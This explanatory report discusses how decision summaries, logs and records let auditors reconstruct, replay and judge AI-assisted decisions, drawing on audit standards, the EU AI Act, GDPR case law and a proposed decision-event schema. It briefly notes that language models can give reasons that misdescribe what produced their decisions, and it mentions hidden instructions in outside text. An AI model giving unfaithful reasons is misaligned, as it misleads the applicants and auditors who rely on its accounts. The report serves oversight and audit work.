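# Decision summaries as audit evidence for AI systems: what they let an auditor reconstruct and where they fall short

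## Decision summaries, decision records and what an auditor does with them

A decision summary is a short structured account of one decision that an AI system made or helped to make. Its fields give the outcome, the inputs, the reasons, the system's confidence, the known limitations and any human review. Lenders, employers, insurers and public agencies use AI systems to score applications, rank candidates and flag cases, and months later someone may have to work out what happened in one case and whether the decision was right. The summary is the obvious place to start, but how much an auditor can learn from it depends on what else the organisation kept, who wrote the summary and what kind of system made the decision.

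An invented example shows the form. A lender uses a statistical model to estimate the risk that an applicant will default, meaning fail to repay, and a rule refuses any application with an estimated risk above 0.25. One applicant scores 0.31. The lender's software produces this summary:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Loan refused |
| Inputs | Application form and credit file; estimated default risk 0.31; cut-off 0.25 |
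| Reasons | High ratio of debt to income |
| Confidence | 0.9 |
| Limitations | The model may be less accurate for some applicants |
| Human review | A loan officer approved the refusal |

Every entry in the table could be true, but a reader who has only the table cannot tell, because no entry refers to a document or test that would show whether it is.

### Records, logs and explanations

The decision record is everything the lender kept about this decision: the application, the credit file as it stood that day, the version of the model, the text of the rule and the officer's notes. The summary draws on the record, and an auditor checks the summary against it. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for a single document that preserves the step between evidence and outcome. Brandes argues that organisations usually keep the inputs and the result, but less often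 record which rule they applied, on whose authority and within what limits. In the loan case, that would leave a credit file and a refusal letter, but nothing to show who set the cut-off at 0.25.

A log is more mechanical. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as a record of events in an organisation's systems and networks, and software writes most of it automatically. One decision can leave entries in several logs. The scoring service logs a model call, the rule engine logs a comparison, and the case system logs a click by the officer, but those entries may not be linked. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, calls this the Fragmented Trace Problem. The paper surveys more than 25 existing formats and finds none that holds model output, rule evaluation, links between systems and governance information in one structure, though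 the survey also helps justify the format Solozobov proposes.

Logs also tend to omit the options a system rejected. Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, compared the log of an admission controller, a gate that accepts or rejects one proposed action at a time, with a record of the same decisions in Chernov's own format, which also lists the alternatives and why the system rejected them. The log contained enough information to answer two of six audit questions, and the fuller record contained enough to answer all six. Chernov chose the questions, so the result is more useful for describing the gap than for measuring its size. In a hiring example from the trade publication TechTarget, a log can show that a recruiter moved a candidate forward, even though the recruiter may have read only a software-written summary of the interview.

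The explanation sent to the applicant is written for yet another reader. *Documentation*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), lists the explanation as one of many items that an organisation should document, along with who received it and how. It also advises organisations to leave technical detail and commercially sensitive information out of what they send to recipients, though an auditor may need that detail. A letter stating "your debts are high relative to your income" can be clear, honest and useful to the applicant without containing a model version, a cut-off or a person's name.

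Writers have not agreed on a name for the decision summary or for the fuller records related to it. Solozobov writes of decision traces and decision events, Chernov of decision artifacts. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes an evidence record for each decision, which includes reports from the enforcing components on whether they carried it out. In *TRACE* (2026), the TRACE record holds the reasoning behind an AI agent's commitment, and the accompanying discipline forbids any lasting change of state without one. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) uses the term "receipt" and focuses on whether the evidence is already in durable storage when the system reports back. Abak makes the finest division in *AIREP* (2026), proposing separate signed records for the decision, the instruction, the action and the observed effect,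 because evidence of one is not evidence of the next. For example, a recorded refusal does not show that the applicant was told about it.

### Who audits, and what counts as evidence

ISO 9000, the international vocabulary of quality management, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and evaluating it against criteria (text reproduced on the EU Agency for Railways' *Audit* page). For the loan, the criteria might be the lender's own credit policy or a law against discrimination.

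ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) sort audits by the auditor's relation to the organisation. In a first-party audit, the lender's internal auditors conduct the audit. In a second-party audit, an outsider with a stake conducts it, as when a bank audits the vendor that sold it a scoring model. In a third-party audit, an independent body conducts it. These bodies include certification and assurance firms and regulators acting under statute. A judge who reviews a decision is not an auditor in this sense but works from much the same file, and Brandes points out that US courts judge an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave at the time.

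According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), internal auditors have the easiest access, but outsiders do not regard their findings as independent. External AI auditing is still limited. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a scoping review, found that most of the AI audits it covered lacked an external, independent auditor and that over half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role. About two-thirds of the audits were concepts or proposals.

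Financial auditing has a more settled account of evidence. *AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, defines evidence as all the information an auditor uses to reach a conclusion, including information that contradicts management's assertions. Evidence must be relevant to the assertion being tested, and it must be reliable. Independent sources are generally more reliable than internal ones, evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than second-hand evidence, and originals are more reliable than copies. There must also be enough evidence, though a larger quantity does not make up for poor quality. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) define evidence as sufficient when a prudent, informed and competent person could repeat the work and reach the same conclusions.

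By itself, the loan summary does badly on these tests. The lender's software generated it, it describes the lender's own conduct, and the auditor obtained it from the lender.

An auditor must first define the claim that the evidence is meant to support. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) requires four things before anyone opens a record: the policy and its version, the actions and period in question, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Every refusal in March followed version 3 of the credit policy" might meet these requirements, but "Our lending is fair" does not. In the paper's teaching case, a firm states that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. One email went out after a confirmation in the agent's own chat window, but the server that issues permissions held none that covered it. The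 chat entry is decent evidence that the interface logged a confirmation under a user's account, but it does not establish the approval that the firm's policy required.

### Reconstructing, replaying and judging

Reconstructing the refusal means establishing from the record alone what the lender decided, from which inputs, with which version of the model and the rule, and under whose authority. Replaying it means running the same system on the same inputs and checking whether it produces 0.31 and a refusal again. Judging it means deciding whether the lender was right to refuse. An auditor who succeeds at one of these has not thereby settled the other two.

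An auditor can often reconstruct a decision that nobody can replay, for example because the supplier has withdrawn the model or because part of the decision was a person's judgement. Brandes counts the record of such a decision as adequate on this point if it states that nobody can repeat the decision, and why. Exact replay can also fail when everything is still in place. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that the output of language models on a provider's servers varies from run to run even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove random choice, because rounding depends on how the provider batches requests.

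Replay can also reproduce a decision without showing how the system reached it. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran AI agents repeatedly on synthetic financial tasks. In one task, the agent investigated a data problem and then chose to fix it, escalate it or quarantine the data. One configuration reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of 50 cases, but it called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. On a record with a negative trade price, all three runs ended in quarantine, but only one called the tool that escalates to a human. An auditor who compared only the final labels would have scored that case as a perfect replay. A small number of reruns can also miss inconsistent decisions. If a system gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, independently on each run, the chance that all k runs agree is 0.9^k + 0.1^k, which is 73%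 for three runs and about 43% for eight. Reruns also can't show whether anyone had authority to set the cut-off, however many there are.

An auditor needs material from outside the record to judge a decision. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the example of a payment that would score 0.85 for fraud risk on correct data but scores 0.62 because a data table is stale, and so falls below the threshold for review. The record accurately shows what the system received, and a replay on the recorded inputs returns 0.62, but the decision is still wrong. The loan decision could be wrong in the same way if the credit file listed a debt that the applicant had already paid off. Even when the inputs are correct, somebody has to justify the 0.25 cut-off with something other than the model's output.

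A reconstruction is only as accurate as the record it relies on. Brandes wrote a record that was complete, specific and false, and it passed every automatic check. To distinguish it from a true record, an auditor would have to inspect the cited items or obtain a second record from a party that the decision-maker does not control. A true record is useful to an auditor even when the decision was bad, because it lets a reviewer locate the error.

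### Four kinds of system

Fixed-rule systems apply conditions that people wrote, such as "refuse if estimated risk exceeds 0.25". The same inputs and rules give the same result, so replay is straightforward, and the rule that fired is the reason for the decision. Solozobov rated four system designs on which of six categories of evidence they supply without extra instrumentation, and fixed rules supplied five. The ratings are one author's coding of the designs and are not based on measurements from live systems.

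A trained scoring model is a formula that software has fitted to past cases. It outputs a number, such as the 0.31 in the loan example. If the lender keeps the exact version, the model will return the same score for the same inputs. But nobody can read its learned weights as an explicit rule, so the stated reasons usually come from a separate tool that approximates the model's behaviour. Solozobov gave trained models with a human reviewer one category out of six. Hybrids, which pass a model's score to written rules, got three because the rules provide explicit thresholds. The invented lender runs a hybrid, with a loan officer at the end.

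A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Given a loan application, it can write a decision and a fluent paragraph of reasons. Many models also write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before the answer. The model generates the reasons the same way it generates the decision, and experiments have found that the reasons can misdescribe what produced the decision.

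Agents are systems, now usually built on language models, that act through tools. They do things such as query databases, send emails, move files or make payments, and they choose each step based on the last result. A lending agent might fetch the credit file, look up the employer and write to the applicant before it decides anything. The decision then depends on a series of calls, each with a tool name, the arguments sent and the result returned, and a gap in the record of any call can hide information that mattered. Solozobov gave a rating of zero out of six to systems in which several agents delegate to one another. The rating does not cover simpler single agents with a fixed set of tools.

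### What would show each entry to be true

The outcome is the easiest entry in the loan summary to check, since it should match the lender's accounts and the letter to the applicant. The inputs are harder to check. The entry "credit file" doesn't record what the file contained, so an auditor would want the file as it stood on the day of the decision, preferably from the credit bureau, along with the versions of the model and the cut-off rule then in force.

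The stated reason is a claim about cause. If the high debt ratio led to the refusal, lowering the ratio and rerunning the model should lower the estimated risk, perhaps to below 0.25. If the model still returns 0.31, the high ratio did not affect the score.

The confidence figure has no stated meaning. It cannot be the probability of default, which the model estimated at 0.31. If it means that about 90% of such decisions turn out right, confirming it would require a large set of past decisions with known outcomes, but the lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

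The limitation applies to almost any model and any applicant, so an auditor cannot use it. If the entry named a condition, such as fewer than twelve months of credit history, and gave the model's error rate for applicants who meet it, the auditor could check whether this applicant was one of them.

An auditor can see from the case system that an officer's account approved the refusal at a certain minute. To show that a human review took place, the auditor would look for what was on the officer's screen, how long it was open, and whether that officer had ever overturned a refusal. Even with every record present, the auditor can't establish what the officer understood, a limit that Zhao and colleagues accept for approvals generally.

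## What laws and audit standards require the record to show

Financial auditing already has a test for whether a written record is good enough. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, an auditor's working papers must contain enough information for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job to understand the procedures, evidence and conclusions, and to tell who did the work, who reviewed it and on what dates. An experienced auditor is one who has a reasonable understanding of auditing and has studied the company's industry. The PCAOB adapted the wording from the standard for US government audits when it proposed the test. ISA 230, the international counterpart, has a nearly identical test and also requires that the experienced auditor be able to understand the significant professional judgements behind the conclusions.

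Both standards govern the auditor's own file, and neither requires a lender to document a refused loan this way. The test is still useful for judging a decision record, because someone who opens the record a year later is in much the same position as the newcomer in the test. The loan summary fails this test as well, since it gives neither the officer's name nor a date.

### What the audit test would mean for an AI decision

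*AS 1215* requires auditors to prepare a summary, called the engagement completion document, that identifies every significant finding in the audit. The summary may contain all the information a reader needs or refer to other papers that contain it. Together, the summary and those papers must be specific enough for a reviewer to understand the findings thoroughly. A decision summary could work the same way, with each entry pointing to a stored document such as the dated credit file or the credit policy in force at the time.

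The standard also requires the file to include information on significant findings that contradicts the auditor's final conclusions, along with records of disagreements within the team. For the refused loan, contradictory information might be a second credit report showing lower debts, or an earlier run of the model that returned 0.22. Software that starts with the outcome and writes a summary to explain it will tend to leave such information out.

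If the file does not show that an auditor carried out a procedure, the auditor needs other persuasive evidence that it happened. An oral explanation can clarify a written document but is not enough on its own. A loan officer who remembers checking the debt figure could explain a cryptic note in the file, but could not make up for a missing one. Asking a language model a year later why it refused an applicant would usually produce even weaker evidence, because the model has no memory of the case and writes a new answer.

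For the same reason, the date of each entry matters. Auditors must assemble the final file within 14 days of releasing their report and keep it for seven years. After the file closes, they may add to it but not delete anything, and each addition must carry its date, its author's name and the reason for it. A lender that followed this rule could still write a fuller account of a refusal after the applicant complained, but the date would show that it was written after the decision.

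How much to write down depends partly on how much judgement the work required. A refusal under a fixed rule might need only the rule, the inputs and the result. If a language model weighed an applicant's explanation for a missed payment, the record would need to contain much more. A sign-off is also not enough on its own. In explaining its proposal, the PCAOB noted that initialled steps in an audit programme still need supporting papers, and the entry "A loan officer approved the refusal" arguably needs them too.

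The experienced-auditor test is about whether a stranger can understand a record, so a false one like Brandes's could pass it. Under the reliability rules in AS 1105, auditors who rely on information from the company must also test its accuracy and completeness, or test the company's controls over them. They must also consider whether the information is precise and detailed enough for their purpose. For a month of loan summaries, an auditor might test accuracy by comparing a sample with the scores in the model server's log. The auditor might then test completeness by comparing the number of summaries with the number of applications received, because checking only the existing summaries would not reveal a missing one.

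### Logs and instructions under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies most of its record-keeping duties to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, and AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as toys and medical devices. The law firm Cooley (2026) includes credit and insurance among the high-risk uses, so the loan model would probably fall under Annex III. Some duties fall on the provider, which builds the system, and others on the deployer, which uses it. A lender that builds a model and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer.

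Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the law as it stands after this year's changes. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or may have undergone a substantial modification;
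- helping the provider monitor the system after it reaches the market;
- letting the deployer monitor the system in operation.

The list does not include reconstructing an individual decision. The article requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", and a regulator could argue that a loan-decision system needs a trace of each loan. But the article does not expressly require the log to hold the applicant's data, the score, the cut-off or the model version, and it does not mention reasons for the decision.

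Article 12 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. For those systems, the log must show at least when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. This would give an auditor a good start on investigating a wrongful match but might leave very little for investigating a missed one, because the minimum covers input data only where the search found a match. Even for these systems, the article does not require a record of how close the match was or why the software treated it as one.

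Article 13 covers the instructions a provider supplies with the system. They must state the level of accuracy the provider tested for, the metrics used, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. When appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for the groups of people on whom deployers will use it. Where applicable, they must describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", so the law does require this document to be accurate.

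These facts describe the system in general, but an auditor can use them to check a single summary. If the instructions for the loan model listed a higher error rate for one group of applicants, the auditor could ask why the summary of a refusal in that group did not mention it. The instructions must also cover the human oversight measures that Article 14 requires and, where relevant, explain how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

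### How long the evidence lasts and who can see it

Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers to keep automatic logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Under Article 18, the provider must keep technical documentation available to authorities for ten years after the system reaches the market. An auditor who arrives in the third year might therefore find a full description of how the model was supposed to work but no log of how it handled a particular application. A lender would struggle to defend six months as "appropriate" for five-year loans, but the Act does not give a figure for lending.

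Each duty also covers only logs under that party's control. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, the vendor may hold the log of the model call while the lender holds the log of the officer's click, and neither has to keep the other's log. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. It does not require such an agreement between the provider and the lender that uses the finished system, so a lender that expects an audit would benefit from a contract that gives it access to the vendor's logs.

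A competent authority can obtain logs from the provider on a reasoned request, and deployers must cooperate with authorities. The refused applicant has no such right to the logs, but can complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Some countries may not have set up this authority yet. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) expected most member states to miss the August 2026 deadline for doing so.

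Under Article 86, the applicant can obtain an explanation. The right applies to decisions that a deployer takes based on output from an Annex III system, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

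The loan summary would be a weak basis for that explanation. It gives a reason but does not show whether the officer exercised judgement or merely confirmed the score, which is part of what "role" means. Article 86 seems to imply that the explanation must be accurate, since a false one is arguably not meaningful, but it provides no method for testing an explanation and no right to see the evidence behind it.

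### The dates, and the odd position of Article 86

In July 2026 the EU postponed most of these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. For Annex III uses, the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027, and for Annex I products they start on 2 August 2028. The earlier dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The postponement covers the articles on logs, instructions, oversight and retention, so as of December 2026 no lender or vendor has to comply with them yet.

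The right to an explanation under Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in a later chapter on enforcement and remedies, so it keeps the general application date. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that this date is unchanged except for provisions with dates of their own.

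It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet, though. It covers decisions based on "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and Article 6(2), which classifies those systems as high-risk, does not apply until December 2027. A company could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. Someone seeking an explanation today could reply that the list itself is already law and that the legislators could have postponed Article 86 if they had meant to.

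The company can also argue from the transitional rule in Article 111. For high-risk systems that reach the market before the postponed rules apply, the regulation binds operators, including deployers, only if the design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this also exempts every Annex III system now in use from Article 86, at least until 2 December 2027. But according to Recital 39 of the Omnibus, the exemption is mainly meant to give providers more time, so a narrower reading is possible. The safest conclusion for an auditor is that Article 86 formally applies but its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain.

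The transitional rule will matter long after 2027. Recital 39 applies it by type and model, so one unit lawfully on the market before the deadline exempts later units of the same design. A lender could buy a scoring product in 2029 that never needed Article 12 logs, because the vendor first sold it in 2027 and has not significantly changed it. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. Before reporting missing logs as a breach, an auditor should therefore check when the model first reached the market and what has changed in it since.

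### The missing logging standards

Article 12 does not specify the detailed content of a log, which technical standards are supposed to define. ISO/IEC 24970, an international project on logging for AI systems, had reached the draft international standard stage in 2025. The European draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

The European work has more legal weight because standards written to support the Act can give providers a presumption of conformity. According to Data Protection Report, that presumption arises once the EU publishes the standards in its Official Journal. A provider that followed the logging standard would then be presumed to have met the requirements it covers, and an authority that disagreed would have to show why. Providers are therefore likely to make the events listed in the standard the usual content of their logs.

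Delays to the standards were one of the main reasons for the Omnibus. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Council and the Parliament both rejected tying the new dates to the arrival of supporting measures and chose fixed dates instead. The duties will therefore begin in December 2027 even if the standards are late again. Until then, a company designing a log can work from the three purposes in Article 12 and its own judgement of what an auditor will need.

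### Data protection law and reasons that were actually applied

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to many of these decisions. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them, chiefly those that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects.

The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month, after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's finances inadequate. The customer wanted to know how the company had reached that result. The Court held that the organisation responsible must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to obtain the result.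 The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

The Court also suggested that an adequate explanation might tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. For the refused loan, the lender might state that the model would have put the risk below 0.25 if the applicant's debts had been a fifth lower. The lender would learn this from a counterfactual test, which reruns the model with one input changed. To make the statement honestly, the lender needs the original inputs, the version of the model that scored them and the cut-off in force at the time. The right to an explanation is therefore an indirect reason to keep a good decision record.

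Companies often object that such details are trade secrets. The Court requires an organisation that makes this objection to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. A summary written for the applicant can omit the model's weights, but the organisation may still have to produce them for a judge.

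Having a human reviewer does not automatically exempt a decision from these rules. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21, 2023), the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving the score draws strongly on it. Where a person exercises real judgement and the GDPR right falls away, Article 86 of the AI Act may help, because it covers decisions based on an AI system's output even if software did not decide alone. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, questions how much Article 86 adds if the GDPR already contains that right, but argues that it can still be useful. Article 86 could probably add most to decisions with a human reviewer.

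### What financial supervisors expect

Banks have long had to document their models for supervisors. The US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, called for documentation detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works, its limitations and its main assumptions. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority went further in its supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in 2024 for banks that use internal models to calculate their capital. Under SS1/23, documentation should be detailed enough for an independent third party with relevant expertise to understand the model and replicate its results.

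This is close to the experienced-auditor test but adds replication. But supervisors' guidance of this kind is about the model, so a bank could document the model's design and validation excellently yet keep no copy of the credit file it fed in for a particular applicant. The AI Act does little to close that gap. It lets financial institutions keep their AI logs as part of the documentation they already hold under financial services law, and it treats their existing governance rules as satisfying the general duty to monitor a system in use. The practical advantage for a bank's auditor is that the logs should be in the same archive as the model papers.

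### Events, reasons and accurate reasons

Laws and audit standards differ in whether they require a record of what happened, an explanation of why, or an explanation that matches what actually produced the decision.

| Rule | Subject | Events | Reasons | Accuracy of the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AS 1215 and ISA 230 | One audit | Yes, with names and dates | Yes | Evidence in the file must support them |
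| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | A system in operation | Yes | No | Not covered |
| AI Act, Article 13 | A system in general | No | Help with interpreting outputs | The instructions must be correct |
| AI Act, Article 86 | One decision | The AI system's role | The main elements | Implied at most |
| GDPR, Article 15, after C-203/22 | One decision | No | Yes | The principles must be those actually applied |
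| PRA SS1/23 | A model | No | How the model works | An outsider should be able to replicate results |

The GDPR comes closer than other EU rules on individual decisions to requiring accurate reasons. A comparable US rule requires lenders' refusal notices to state the factors that actually affected the decision. Neither the GDPR nor the Court prescribes how to measure an explanation's accuracy, so an organisation has to choose a method and defend it.

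The duties to keep logs and to give true reasons also come from different laws, and complying with one does not ensure compliance with the other. A lender could keep a log that meets a narrow reading of Article 12, delete it after six months, and receive a GDPR request in the seventh month. It would still have to explain to the applicant the principles it actually applied, but it might no longer have the inputs or the model version needed to identify them.

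## Inputs, versions and rules: the facts needed to retrace a decision

To answer that request in the seventh month, the lender must be able to retrace the refusal from the data that went in, through what the model and the rule did with it, to what came out. Brandes suggests testing whether a record needs a given fact by asking what a reader could no longer do if only that fact were missing. If the reader loses nothing, the record can omit it.

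Running this test on the loan refusal and similar decisions leaves eight kinds of fact:

| Fact | What to keep | What an auditor cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as received | The values the system read, with the source and date of each | Rerun the model, or tell bad data from a bad model |
| Model and prompt version | A fixed identifier, the full instructions and the settings | Say which system made the decision |
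| Retrieved documents and tool results | The text or values that came back, as well as the query | See what the system knew beyond the application form |
| Rules and thresholds in force | The text of the rule, its version and who approved it | Check that the score should have led to this outcome |
| Alternatives considered | Each option and why the system dropped it | Tell whether a better option was available |
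| Outcome | The final decision, and the system's proposal if a person changed it | Compare a rerun with anything |
| Time | When the system decided and when someone wrote the record | Match the decision to the right versions |
| Identity | The account that acted and the people or agents behind it | Establish who had authority |

To retrace a decision, an auditor needs the same inputs the system received. A fresh copy of the credit file may no longer list a debt that was there when the lender made its decision, so rerunning the system on that copy wouldn't test the original decision. To save space or protect privacy, some systems store only a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data. Solozobov recommends this for personal data. An auditor can use the hash to confirm that a copy of the file matches the one the system received, but nobody can recover the debt figure from it, so somebody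 still has to keep the file.

For a language model, the version includes the prompt, the settings, the tool definitions and the parser (the code that turns the model's text into a decision) as well as the model itself, because each can change the outcome. In Khatchadourian's first replay study, when the parser could not find a permitted answer in the model's text, it entered "quarantine" by default in one task and "investigate" in the other. The logs did not mark these defaults, so nobody can now tell which quarantine decisions came from the model and which from the parser.

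To retrace a decision, an auditor needs the arguments and results of each tool call as well as the tool's name. In July 2026, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran Claude Sonnet 5 three times on the same data-quality problem. Each time, the model called the same four tools in the same order and escalated the case to a human. But in the first run it worded a search for earlier fixes differently and got no results, while in the other two it found an entry on 50 earlier cases that had ended in escalation. The three runs would look identical in a log of tool names, although the model had less evidence for its decision in the first.

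A record should also include an explanation of why the rule applied to the facts. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that restrict content to give the user a statement of reasons and file a copy in a public database. Brandes examined 25 of these statements, each from a different platform. In 18 of them, the platform gave no free-text explanation of why the item fell under the rule it cited. The count is approximate because a language model did the coding, which Brandes then checked. A stricter reading raises the count to 24.

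Some systems have no alternatives to record. The loan model, for example, produces one number and does not evaluate a smaller loan. Alternatives matter more when a system picks from several options or when several agents disagree. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes a session in which one agent proposes a fix, a second evaluates its impact, a third warns that outside text may contain hidden instructions, and a fourth checks whether policy requires human approval. The record includes the proposal, the warning, the policy version and the dissenting views, as well as the final recommendation.

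An auditor needs the time of the decision to know which credit file, model and cut-off applied, since all three may be different a week later. Brandes's software also flags any record dated more than 24 hours after its decision, though it would not detect a false date.

Identity is harder to trace when agents act for people. Suppose a loan officer asks one agent to process an application, and that agent passes the task to a second, which queries the credit bureau through a shared service account. If the log names only the service account, an auditor can't tell whose authority the second agent was using.

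### Solozobov's Decision Event Schema

The Decision Event Schema turns a list like this into a file format. It is a JSON Schema, which means that software can check whether a record has the required fields and whether each holds the right type of data. There is one record per decision, with six groups of properties:

- **Decision context:** what triggered the decision, the inputs with their sources and versions, and the configuration at the time.
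- **Decision logic:** the rules that ran, or the model's identifier and score, and how the system combined them into an output.
- **Decision boundary:** the other systems that fed into the decision or used its result, and what happens if one of them fails.
- **Decision quality indicators:** confidence, the age and completeness of the inputs, and the level of risk.
- **Human override record:** whether a person changed the output and, if so, who, when, why and from what to what.
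- **Temporal metadata:** the time, a sequence number and a link to the previous record that helps to expose tampering.

Solozobov argues that evidence must be reconstructable, evaluable and produced by the system at the time of the decision. Reconstructable evidence lets someone work out afterwards how the decision came about, and evaluable evidence lets them judge whether the process was adequate to the risk. Many logs hold enough to replay a decision but not to evaluate it, because they don't show whether the right data was available or whether the model suited the task. The schema seals each finished record with a hash. Information that arrives later, such as whether a borrower repaid, goes into a separate linked record, so an auditor can tell it apart from what was recorded at the time.

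A payments company may make thousands of decisions a second and would struggle to store everything about each one. Solozobov therefore defines three tiers of evidence:

| Tier | Estimated size | Contents | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightweight | 200–500 bytes | Identifier, type of decision, type of logic, output, whether a person overrode it, time and sequence data | Every decision |
| Sampled | 2–5 KB | The above, plus the inputs and a shortened account of the logic and quality | Decisions that cross a risk or confidence threshold |
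| Full | 5–20 KB | All six groups | High-stakes or unusual decisions |

At the lightweight tier, the loan record would show that a hybrid system refused a loan at a certain time and that nobody overrode it. It would not include the credit file, the score or the cut-off. An auditor could use such records to count refusals but not to retrace one. Solozobov advises at least the sampled tier for every decision by a system that is high-risk under the EU AI Act. Each record also includes its tier, so an auditor can tell when the company has shortened a record on purpose. The sizes are estimates, and Solozobov had not yet benchmarked a working implementation.

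### Tracing a missed fraud

Solozobov gives the example of a payment that a model scores at 0.72 for fraud risk. The threshold for review is 0.75, so the payment goes through, and it later proves fraudulent. The score, the threshold or the combination of the two could be at fault.

To test a recorded score of 0.72, an investigator needs the inputs and the exact version of the model to run it again. If the model returns 0.72, it worked as built, and the next step is to compare the inputs with the source data, because a complete record can still contain wrong data. If the model returns 0.81, the record lists the wrong model or inputs, or something changed the score before the rule was applied.

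To check the threshold, the investigator starts from the rule's version, which should lead to its text, date and approver. Suppose the company's policy set a threshold of 0.70 for first payments to a new recipient, but the rule engine applied the general threshold of 0.75. The payment, which scored 0.72, should then have gone to review, and there may be nothing wrong with the score. If the policy set the threshold at 0.75, the engine applied it correctly. Judging whether 0.75 was a sensible choice requires evidence from many payments, not just one missed fraud.

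The combination of score and threshold can fail even when each looks reasonable. Suppose analysts chose a threshold of 0.75 for version 4 of the model, and version 5 gives slightly lower scores to the same payments. A payment that used to score 0.78 now scores 0.72 and is not reviewed. To find this, the investigator needs both the model version and the threshold history. Solozobov points out that data scientists usually own the model while a business or compliance team owns the rule, and that their systems may keep separate logs for different lengths of time.

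The schema would help with all of this, but it has no dedicated field for the value of a threshold. It has a field for threshold alerts, but this payment did not cross a threshold and would not trigger one. The schema also records the version of the rule that ran rather than its text, so the company must keep the text of every old version.

The tiers are a bigger problem because the frauds a model misses are likely to have the least detailed records. A payment that stays below the review threshold looks routine, so unless something else flags it, the company would keep only the lightweight record, without the score or the rule. The company could reduce this problem by also keeping fuller records for a random sample of routine payments or for those just below the threshold.

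### What each type of system records without extra work

The six groups are also the categories behind Solozobov's ratings of system types, which count only what a system supplies by construction, without extra instrumentation. As shares of six, the ratings are:

| System | Share | Groups filled by construction |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.83 | All but the temporal metadata |
| Scoring model combined with rules | 0.50 | Logic, boundary, overrides |
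| Scoring model with human review | 0.17 | Logic |
| Several agents that delegate to one another | 0.00 | None |

A hybrid gets a higher share than a scoring model with a human reviewer, even though it may be more automated, because its written rules specify when a case must go to a person. The scoring model's reviewer may step in at any point for any reason.

The shares are one author's analytical ratings, not measurements, and they depend heavily on how one scores groups that a company could fill with extra work. If each of these groups counts as half a point, the shares become 0.92, 0.75, 0.58 and 0.17. The order stays the same, but scoring models with human review gain the most, because extra logging and explanation tools could supply much of what they lack. Solozobov rates four of the six groups for systems of several agents as impossible to fill or hidden inside the models.

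The definitions also shift between Solozobov's papers. In the schema, the decision boundary concerns links between systems, but in the ratings it is the line between outcomes, such as a threshold. The ratings also give scoring models full credit for logic because their stored weights reproduce the score. Yet according to the paper that introduces the schema, logging alone cannot fill the logic group for neural networks. The order is plausible, but the exact shares are not very reliable.

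### Records that let an auditor re-derive the choice

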